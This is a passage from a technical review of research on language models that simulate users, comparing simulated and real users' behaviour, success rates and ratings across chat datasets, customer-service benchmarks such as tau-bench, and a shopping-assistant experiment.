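One remedy is to show the model how real users write. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UXBench Pro* with 150 real conversations from a widely used Chinese assistant. Their simulator received the first part of a conversation and a short profile of the user, then continued in the user's place. The profile included details such as age, education and how often the person rated answers. In one version, the simulator also received three messages, selected by a search program from about 136,000, that real users had written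 in similar situations. The researchers tried both versions with 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The examples of real messages made the simulated continuation closer in meaning to the real one for 11 of the 12 models. They usually did not improve simulated feedback, such as disliking an answer or asking for a new one. On each of three measures of how well the simulated feedback matched the real feedback, the examples helped only three of the ten models with complete results, and the average score fell slightly. Examples can evidently teach a model how users phrase things without teaching it when they are dissatisfied.

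Repetition was a separate problem from similarity in meaning or style. GPT-5.2 had the highest similarity in meaning of all 12 models before the examples were added and the second highest afterwards. Yet it had the lowest similarity in style, and its rate of repetition was about 0.18 above that of real users. Claude Opus 4.8 was only moderately good at matching style but repeated itself about as much as real users do. Choosing a simulator by any one of these measures leaves its error on the others unknown.

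Hong and colleagues also asked the simulators to rate their own experience after each reply, from 1 to 5, on four scales such as progress towards the goal. Hunyuan-3, the best of the 12 at matching users' style, never changed any of its four ratings in 82% of conversations. Other models received more detailed descriptions of each rating and had to cite evidence before choosing one. None of them kept all four ratings unchanged in more than 5.7% of conversations. The instructions may not explain all of the improvement, because the two sets went to different models.

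Ratings that vary can also be inaccurate. All four ratings fell when the simulated user gave negative feedback, but Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't validate the ratings, because the same model produced both the ratings and the feedback. Simulated users whose profile described them as silent gave explicit feedback in 8% of conversations, while those described as expressive gave it in more than 97%. This is good evidence that the model follows its profile, but real people who often give feedback may not do so in nearly every conversation.

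### When the user stops

Many real conversations are very short, but the models in Ivey and colleagues' study failed to reproduce this. Depending on the model, they continued the conversation in 87% to 99% of cases, whereas human annotators expected the person to stop in about half of the cases they judged.

Every model predicted endings worse than a coin toss would have. The score used (F1) penalises a model for each real ending it misses, so a model that rarely stops will score badly even if it stops at the right moments. The models were also about equally likely to stop whether or not the real person had, which is stronger evidence that they predict endings poorly. The annotators stopped more often in the conversations that had really ended, so the first two messages do contain some clues about whether the person will stop.

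The instructions had a large effect on how often the model ended a conversation. It ended 13% of English conversations when told to reason about whether the person had already got what they wanted, but only 1% with a prompt designed mainly to override its polite, long-winded style. However, the reasoning prompt was worse on many of the text measures, so deciding whether to write and deciding what to write may need different instructions.

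In the planning conversations, simulated users made the opposite error and stopped too early, after an average of 3.8 turns compared with 4.4 for people. The gap was largest when the task was to learn a skill (2.8 turns compared with 4.1) and almost disappeared for travel. The different procedures probably explain the contradiction. Wang and colleagues' program asked the simulated user after every reply whether to end the conversation, and a user who has already requested a complete plan has less left to ask. The models in the WildChat study had to judge whether a stranger with an unstated goal would write again, and they almost always wrote something. The length of a simulated conversation therefore seems to depend heavily on how the designer asks the model whether to stop.

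### Comparing the spread of behaviour

The averages so far could hide a lack of variety among simulated users. Some real users type three-word commands, while others explain their whole situation. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how closely the distribution of simulated users' behavior matches that of real users.

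They began with 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. GPT-4o had summarised what each user was trying to achieve, and each simulator received these summaries and pursued the same goals with a new assistant, Qwen3.5-122B. The comparison then had three steps:

1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation. The description covers the user's requests, responses to the assistant, background information and communication style, and it labels the function of each message, such as asking, refusing or thanking. It leaves out the topic, so two users who behave alike get similar descriptions even if one wants a website and the other a spreadsheet. A second model converts the description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for descriptions with similar meanings.
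2. A clustering algorithm (k-means) sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups according to their embeddings. Each group represents one way of behaving.
3. The researchers calculate what share of the real conversations and what share of the simulated ones fall into each group, and measure how far apart the two sets of shares are.

Their main measure for the third step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) is the share of simulated ones and M(c) is the average of the two, then

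JS = ½ Σ P(c) ln(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) ln(Q(c)/M(c))

where each sum runs over all the clusters. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. With natural logarithms, which the published figures appear to use, it reaches about 0.69 if the real and simulated users have no cluster in common.

Suppose there are only two clusters, terse commands and friendly requests, and that simulator A produces friendly requests too often while simulator B never produces them.

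| | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B | Half from A, half from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse commands | 80% | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Friendly requests | 20% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Divergence from real users | 0 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

For simulator A, the average shares are 60% and 40%. The first sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092. The second is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.081. Their average is about 0.086.

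Mehri and colleagues also report two one-sided measures, called KL divergences, which separate two kinds of failure. One is high when the simulator rarely does something real users often do, as when simulator B makes no friendly requests, and the other is high when the simulator often does something they rarely do.

The study tested 24 simulators, 22 of them ordinary models and two trained to behave like users. Its human baseline compared real users with other real users who had similar goals.

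| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the closest simulators were much further from real users than real users were from one another. Writing was harder to simulate than coding. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test, which gave it an advantage. Larger models were not consistently better. For instance, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was closer to real users than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

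As in the 2024 study, the models matched what users want better than how they express it. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence was 0.126 for the way users make requests but 0.550 for communication style. UserLM-8b had the lowest divergence on style, at 0.356. Every simulator had received much the same instructions about typing errors and laziness that Naous and colleagues gave GPT-4o, so this result suggests that training on real messages helps most with style, which instructions fail to fix.

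Mehri and colleagues compared the words used in clusters dominated by real users with those used in clusters dominated by Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated users on coding, to find out which behaviours were responsible. The model reproduced much of the problem-solving, including asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors. It missed the terse users who give orders and treat the exchange as a transaction. It also invented very enthusiastic users who greet the assistant, thank it warmly and say goodbye. Simulators may not reproduce rejections as well in other settings, since Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers push back less often than real ones.

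Comparing the text directly would have missed most of this difference. When the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, the divergence for Qwen3.5-122B on coding fell from 0.387 to 0.039. Both sets of conversations were about the same goals, so they shared much of their vocabulary even where the users behaved differently. Similar text is therefore weak evidence that simulated conversations are realistic.

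The method depends on a language model to describe behaviour accurately. When 15 people were shown sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 87% of the time. This supports the clustering, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions match the conversations, because people judged only the descriptions. The ranking of simulators changed little with different clustering algorithms or numbers of clusters. WildChat is also a limited standard, because it probably overrepresents software developers and the study used only its English conversations.

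### Combining simulators

The invented example shows why a mixture might help. Simulators A and B are both poor, but they err in opposite directions, so drawing half of the conversations from each brings the shares close to the real ones. Mehri and colleagues tried this with real models, choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation.

Combining simulators brought only modest gains, partly because most of them share the same faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together lowered the divergence from real users to 0.226 on coding, compared with 0.246 for the better of the two alone, and to 0.459 on writing, compared with 0.466. Pairing Gemini 3.1 Pro with UserLM-8b gave 0.401 on writing, slightly better than UserLM-8b alone, but made coding slightly worse. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a similar model, gemma-4-31B, made the results worse on both tasks. In 30% of the comparisons between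 simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, which means that many simulators resemble one another far more than they resemble people.

A mixture also does nothing for individual fidelity, because chance decides which simulator plays which person.

### When the assistant replies differently

None of these comparisons shows whether a simulated user would respond as people do if the assistant had written something else. Suppose half of all users receive a correct answer and half a wrong one, and 10% of real users object to the correct answer and 50% to the wrong one, so 30% object overall. A simulator that objects 30% of the time regardless of the answer would match the overall rate exactly, so its divergence would be 0 and its distributional fidelity on this measure would be perfect. But it would have no effect fidelity, because the wrong answer raises the objection rate by 40 percentage points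 among real users and doesn't change it among simulated ones.

Splitting the records by type of reply would reveal this simulator's flaw, but it wouldn't reliably estimate how the type of reply affects people. Users who receive wrong answers may have asked harder questions or explained themselves badly, and they might have objected more to any answer. Replacing a single message, as Ivey and colleagues did, has a similar limitation, because each person in WildChat responded to only one version of the reply.

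In two of the studies, real and simulated users also talked to different assistants. WildChat users talked to ChatGPT, whereas Mehri and colleagues' simulators talked to Qwen3.5, so some of the measured gap may come from the assistant. Their human baseline doesn't correct for this, because both groups of real users had talked to ChatGPT. In the planning study, simulated users talked only to GPT models, while people were assigned at random to GPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek models. People received replies of about 1,300 tokens, compared with about 500 for simulated users. Longer replies may give users more to follow up on, or leave them with less patience for pleasantries.

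A direct test would randomly assign real and simulated users to the same two assistants, one deliberately worse, and compare how much each group's behaviour changes between them. Matching users' writing style would be neither necessary nor sufficient to pass, so a simulator could pass even if its messages were far too long and polite.

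## Customer-service tests repeated with real people

Customer-service tests allow a closer comparison than open conversation because real and simulated customers can bring the same problem to the same assistant. Two groups of researchers have made this comparison using τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to take the simulator's place. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both groups compared how real and simulated customers behaved and how often the assistant succeeded with each.

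### How τ-bench scores an agent

τ-bench contains 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, the agent has a written policy to follow and a set of tools, which are functions for looking things up in a database or changing it. The shop's database lists 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The simulated customer can't see the policy or the database.

The policy often stands in the way of what the customer wants. Mei Davis, the customer in the earlier example, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. She therefore has to choose whichever saves more money, and she also wants to know both amounts. When the conversation ends, the program calculates the agent's reward as

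r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct result, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Otherwise each is 0. For Mei Davis, the agent has to return the bottle, change nothing else and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. If it does everything right but leaves out one of the figures, the reward is 0.

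This only works if each task has a single correct result. Yao and colleagues therefore tried out each instruction with an agent and rewrote it until they saw no ambiguity. Still, when they examined 40 failed conversations in the shop, they found that a typo or ambiguity in the instruction had caused four of the failures. They also point out that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee good service, since an agent could earn it even if it broke the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm.

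Other researchers later found bigger faults. In some airline tasks the customer asks for something the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that sent only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. *AURA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, playing the customer, departed from its instruction in 11 of 50 airline conversations, for example by leaving out details or contradicting the instruction. These lapses did not always make the task fail.

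### Replacing the simulator with people

Zhou and colleagues gave each participant a τ-bench instruction and asked them to play the customer it described in a chat with the agent, then fill in a questionnaire. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models, the newest from early 2026, and developers had trained the other four to act like users or to sound human.

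The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out human conversations in which the person had not played the role properly or had answered the questionnaire carelessly. One researcher checked 51 conversations by hand and agreed with 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 had accepted, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher considered good enough. Screening is a sensible way to remove spam, but it may also have removed people who misunderstood the task in ordinary ways, so the remaining participants could be more reliable than typical customers.

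The researchers compared behaviour on four dimensions:

- Communication style covers features such as message length and politeness.
- Information pattern is how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of strategy.

Each dimension combines several simple counts, such as the percentage of the customer's messages that contain a polite word. The researchers scored each count with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient,

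Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's figure and H is the human one. The score is 100 if the two are equal and 0 if only one of them is zero. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so it scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 47.6.

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
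| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Uncertain ("maybe", "I think") | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| Change of strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

GPT-4o's most striking failure was that it almost never wrote a very short message. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and an order number. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong airline booking. The human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to another booking, even though the agent had already said that booking was for a different trip.

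The Dice score depends only on the ratio between the two figures, which gives rare behaviours a lot of weight. A simulator that never asks for clarification would score 0 even if people do so in only 0.8% of their messages. GPT-4o scores 47.6 for politeness even though its rate is 34 percentage points too high. The score is also a weak test for variance compression because it compares averages. Identical simulated customers could score 100 on politeness if each was polite in 15.3% of their messages.

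Counting words is also a crude way to detect behaviour. The word "instead" is counted as a sign of changing strategy, so a customer who wants the same luggage set "in red instead" would probably count as changing strategy. The error-reaction counts cover every message, not just those that follow an agent's error, so they don't measure how people react to errors. The findings on style are more reliable. A separate classifier trained to recognise formal writing labelled 70% of simulated messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

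### The overall index

Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores to produce their index of resemblance to people. Four are the behavioural dimensions, and a fifth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The sixth is 100 minus the outcome calibration error. To calculate that error, they took the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people at each level of task difficulty, then computed a weighted average of the gaps.

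| | Other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 44.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 67.1 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 45.3 | 48.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
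| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 61.7 | 60.3 |

Even the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, fell well short of people, and newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is more than a year older, scored 74.7. How well a simulator matches people also seems to depend on the setting, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest of all the simulators to real users in the coding conversations that Mehri and colleagues studied.

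Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the simulators that behaved least like people. Yet the success rates of GPT-5.2, the agent being tested, differed between this simulator and people only about as much as they differed between one group of people and another. A developer who only wanted to know how often GPT-5.2 succeeded could have used the simulator, but it would have badly misled someone studying how customers talk.

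With most general-purpose simulators, however, the agent did better than it did with people. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. With all four specially trained models, including UserLM-8b, it succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues describe the general-purpose simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent, because they reveal what they want early, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes, and rarely lose patience. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't show which of these behaviours matters, because the simulators differ from people in all of them at once.

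### Ratings and rewards

Simulated customers were also too generous when they judged the agent. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It rated the same conversations as the participants, using the same questionnaire. On whether the agent felt human-like, its answers averaged 1.11 steps higher than the participants', more than half the length of a scale that ran from no to partially to yes. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, and it also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so lowering all its ratings by the same amount would not correct them.

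The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic reward. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0. In 33% of those that received a reward of 1, they thought it had failed or only partly succeeded. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same in both sets of conversations.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward captures very little of what customers care about. That seems right about the experience of the conversation, but participants' judgments of success aren't necessarily more accurate than the program's, because a customer can't inspect the database. If the agent exchanges the wrong lamp and reports that everything is done, the customer may be satisfied until the parcel arrives. An agent that correctly refuses a request can also earn a reward of 1 from the program and a poor verdict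 from the customer. Of the conversations in which participants blamed a policy for the failure, 81% had a reward of 1. Someone testing an assistant needs both the reward and the customer's verdict, and a simulated customer that matches people on one may not match them on the other.

### Asking the simulator to act more like people

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator behave more like a real user by changing its instructions. On 50 tasks, they gave it a new persona prompt that told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration when the agent made errors.

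| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Uncertain messages | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of strategy | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Outcome calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
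| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt reduced the simulator's politeness and front-loading but made it far too hesitant. The simulator also expressed emotion less often, despite the instruction to show frustration. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

More than half of this fall came from the error-reaction score, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. That score is sensitive to rare behaviours. One of its three parts lost 30 points just because emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The increase in outcome calibration error is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on word counts, though 50 tasks is a small sample. Zhou and colleagues treat the experiment as a first attempt, not as proof that prompting can't work.

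Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found a similar conflict with newer models when comparing several simulators with 483 of the same human conversations. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by 9 percentage points. Adding one set of automatically generated personas made the conversations much harder for a language-model judge to tell from human ones, but increased this error to 22 points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the same personas increased the error from 21 to 34 points. A persona can make a simulated customer sound more natural while making the task harder or the customer less cooperative than real participants were.

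### Participants in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulated customers represent some groups of people better than others. They used 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by number of successes (zero to five), and took three from each level. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions. Eight of the nine groups of participants had about 40 people each, and the other had 22. Every participant completed four tasks.

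Before testing with people, the researchers ran all 115 shop tasks with different models playing the customer and changed nothing else. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator can change an agent's score by nearly 9 points. The agent may have scored highest with Sonnet 4.5 because that model is more capable, or because it had seen the published tasks during training, but the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

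To compare simulated customers with people, they calculated the outcome calibration error as

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The error is 0 if the two rates match at every level. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50.0% with simulated customers, an overall difference of under 5 points. The outcome calibration error was 15.1 points, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate but not in the error. At the hardest level, simulated customers gave a success rate of 0% and people 30.8%. At the fourth level, the figures were 60% and 39.0%.

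| Group | Agent's success rate | Outcome calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All US participants | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Simulated customers matched speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was also 11.2 points lower with the latter group, and the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although one of the groups compared had only 22 participants. Success rates for participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from those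 for young US participants.

The study can't establish that dialect itself caused the gap, because all the participants in the first group were White, all those in the second were Black, and both groups described their own dialect. The agent performed the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Misunderstanding could explain this difference, but so could other causes. A developer who tested the agent only with simulated customers would have seen a success rate of 50.0%, which was almost exactly right for one group but more than 10 points too high for the other.

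The differences in calibration error are less certain than the differences in success. A group of 40 people produces about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. Even if the simulator's true success rate were exactly right at every level, chance would typically produce a calibration error of about 7 points in a group of that size. Chance does not easily explain the larger difference between the two US dialect groups, but it may explain the ranking of India, Kenya and Nigeria. For comparison, the human groups in Zhou and colleagues' study differed from one another by 8.1 points on a similar measure.

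Telling the simulator to be less polite had mixed effects. Simulated customers had used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, so the researchers limited the simulator to one or two polite expressions per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different level of difficulty. The researchers take this as a sign that the prompt matters, but most of these changes could be due to chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, two sets of five attempts will give different numbers of successes about three times in four.

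They also gave simulated customers from the three countries outside the US a typical local name and city. This lowered the calibration error for India by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenya by 8.6. The conversations contained no obvious local expressions, so it is unclear what the model changed. Although the calibration error for India fell, the simulated Indian customers' overall success rate moved further from that of the real ones, to 55.6% compared with 46.2%.

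### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators generally make agents look better than they are. Seshadri and colleagues found the opposite on the hardest tasks, but in both studies the agents' overall success rate was higher with simulated customers than with US participants.

Some of the underestimation also comes from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. The hardest tasks were those the agent had failed in all five attempts with simulated customers, so the simulated success rate was 0% by definition, and the rate with real people could only equal or exceed it. But a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time by chance. Outcomes in τ-bench vary a lot between attempts. Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a given attempt, but its chance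 of completing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%.

One way to estimate how much this matters is to assume that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Tasks with k successes in five attempts would then have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Level | Simulated success in the five attempts | Expected if simulated again | US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
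| Hardest | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| Fourth | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

On this rough assumption, rerunning the simulation would remove nearly half of the gap at the hardest level but hardly change the gap at the fourth, so the fourth-level gap is stronger evidence of miscalibration. Each level contains only three tasks, though, so one unusual task could account for a large part of either gap. Zhou and colleagues reduced each simulator's influence on its own difficulty levels by defining difficulty as the average success rate across all their simulators.

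The two studies also used different agents, and the remaining underestimation could be specific to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o misreads an instruction the same way every time it plays the customer, no agent can complete the task, whereas some people will read the instruction correctly. The mistakes reported in *AURA* show this is possible, but nobody seems to have checked whether it happened in these three tasks.

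### Keeping to the instructions

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested whether simulated customers do what their instructions require. They used 375 tasks from the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, which also covers telephone support and banking. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven models took turns as the customer. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote criteria based on the customer's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol checked them, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. Each task had an average of 5.7 criteria. A typical one might require the customer to give a phone number only after the agent asks for it.

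The score is the share of conversations in which the simulator met every criterion:

F = (1/N) Σ fᵢ

where N is the number of conversations, and fᵢ is 1 if the simulator met all the criteria in conversation i and 0 if it missed any. This is a strict standard. A simulator that met each criterion 97% of the time would score only about 0.84 if its mistakes were independent.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | All instructions kept |
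|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The agent's success rate varied by 15 points depending only on who played the customer, so newer models have not removed the problem that Seshadri and colleagues found. Even when the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of conversations. In one telephone-support task, Gemma 26B, playing the customer, said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still received full reward.

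The most common mistake was revealing information too early, which happened in 480 cases. It lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, and the rate rose in more than half of the comparisons. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had made this mistake. Abandoning or changing the goal was much rarer, with 134 cases, but it lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

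These results cast some doubt on front-loading as the reason agents do better with simulated customers. If front-loading made tasks much easier, agents should have succeeded clearly more often when it occurred. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and customers may reveal more in some tasks than in others. GPT-5.5 may also be so good at asking for information that it gains little from receiving it early. Still, other causes are worth looking for, such as people making more mistakes about what they were supposed to ask for.

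Following instructions is different from resembling people. The simulators in this test were told to reveal information only when the agent asked for it. A real customer who opened with her name and phone number would fail, though that is normal behavior, and so would someone who forgot the second of two requests. No people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison, but people would probably score well below 100%. A simulator could also get a perfect score while always being polite and never writing a short message. Jain and Sandhu describe their measure as fidelity to a contract, not as realism. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also measures instruction-following and resemblance to people separately.

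A useful test needs both. If the simulated customer asks for the wrong product, the reward no longer measures the agent's performance, however natural the request sounds. When Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced τ²-bench in 2025, they similarly separated critical errors, which prevent the agent from completing the task, from benign ones. They found that simulated customers were more reliable in telephone support than in the older settings, because the customer has a limited set of actions. Yet all seven of Jain and Sandhu's simulators had their lowest instruction-following scores in telephone support. Limiting the customer's actions can evidently prevent critical errors without making the customer follow every instruction.

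The grading is imperfect. The same model wrote the criteria and applied them, and only one person checked a sample of the results. In telephone support, the researchers could also compare the grades with a record of what the customer had done. The grader found nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 conversations where the simulator had skipped a required action.

### People playing customers

The participants in both human studies were also playing a role. They were paid to pretend to be customers and lost nothing if the agent returned the wrong item. The comparison is fair because people and models worked from similar instructions, but it measures how well models imitate people who are acting. Real customers might be angrier, more persistent or quicker to give up.

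People playing customers can also misread their instructions, an error real customers don't make because they already know what they want. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty. They attributed 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones to the customer alone. Some of these people were probably unclear or changed their minds, as real customers do, but others may have misread their instructions. If such misreadings were common, the agent's success rate with real customers would be higher than 45.2% or 63.6%, and simulators would inflate it by less than these studies suggest.

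τ-bench can't settle this, because it counts any outcome other than the planned one as a failure. If a participant hears the price and sensibly decides to keep the old lamp, the agent gets no credit for respecting the decision. For estimating a baseline reaction, that decision would be among the most important things to get right. Both studies held such faults constant by using the same tasks for people and simulators, but this doesn't make the faults harmless, since people may change their minds more often.

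Each study also had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found largely the same ranking of the five simulators they tried, but no people talked to that agent. The studies therefore provide no evidence of effect fidelity. A simulator that adds 10 points to every agent's success rate would still identify the best agent. But a simulator that matches people perfectly when the agent is GPT-5.2 could still rank the wrong agent first when GPT-5.2 is compared with a new one.

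## Reactions to better and worse assistants

A simulator can estimate a baseline reaction only if changing the assistant changes the simulated user's behaviour as it would change a person's. Neither customer-service study could test this, because the people in each study talked to only one agent.

### A good and a bad shopping assistant

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested reactions to two shopping assistants of different quality in an experiment at Google. They paid 897 people to look for clothes through a chat window, with four tasks each, such as finding footwear or outerwear. Participants shopped as if for themselves, unlike the customers in τ-bench, who acted out someone else's wishes. The assistant answered each message with text and up to 12 products from an Amazon catalogue. The study produced 4,146 conversations, most of them no longer than three turns.

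A random 80% of the tasks went to a good recommender and the rest to a bad one. The good recommender was a language model that was told to be helpful and had an effective product search. The bad one was told to misread keywords slightly, dwell on the least important requirement, repeat questions and add irrelevant facts, and its search used only part of the information about each product. In one conversation, it answered a request for black heels for a wedding by mentioning that brides in some cultures wear black shoes.

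After each task, participants went back through the conversation and ticked the words that described how they had felt at each turn, such as "satisfied" or "frustrated". They also rated how likely they would be to buy one of the products and answered questions about the conversation as a whole.

| Participants reported | Good recommender | Bad recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 38% | 23% |
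| Frustration | 6% | 16% |
| Confusion | 6% | 10% |
| A natural conversation | 59% | 49% |

People were randomly assigned to a recommender, so the recommender caused these differences, and a simulator with good effect fidelity should reproduce them. The effect on people's decisions was less clear than the effect on their feelings. They accepted recommendations 10.8% less often with the bad recommender, but this difference was not statistically significant.

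### Simulators facing an unfamiliar recommender

Meshi and colleagues tested three simulators built on Google's Gemini models:

- The prompted simulator had long instructions for behaving like a real shopper. They included a warning that its mood would probably worsen if it made no progress, and permission to leave if it was annoyed.
- The retrieval simulator also received, before each message, the three human conversations most similar to its own.
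- The fine-tuned simulator was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that the researchers had trained to predict what participants wrote.

In the main test, the retrieval and fine-tuned simulators learned only from conversations with the good recommender and then talked to the bad one. The researchers compared their behaviour with that of people who had met the bad recommender, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

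D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

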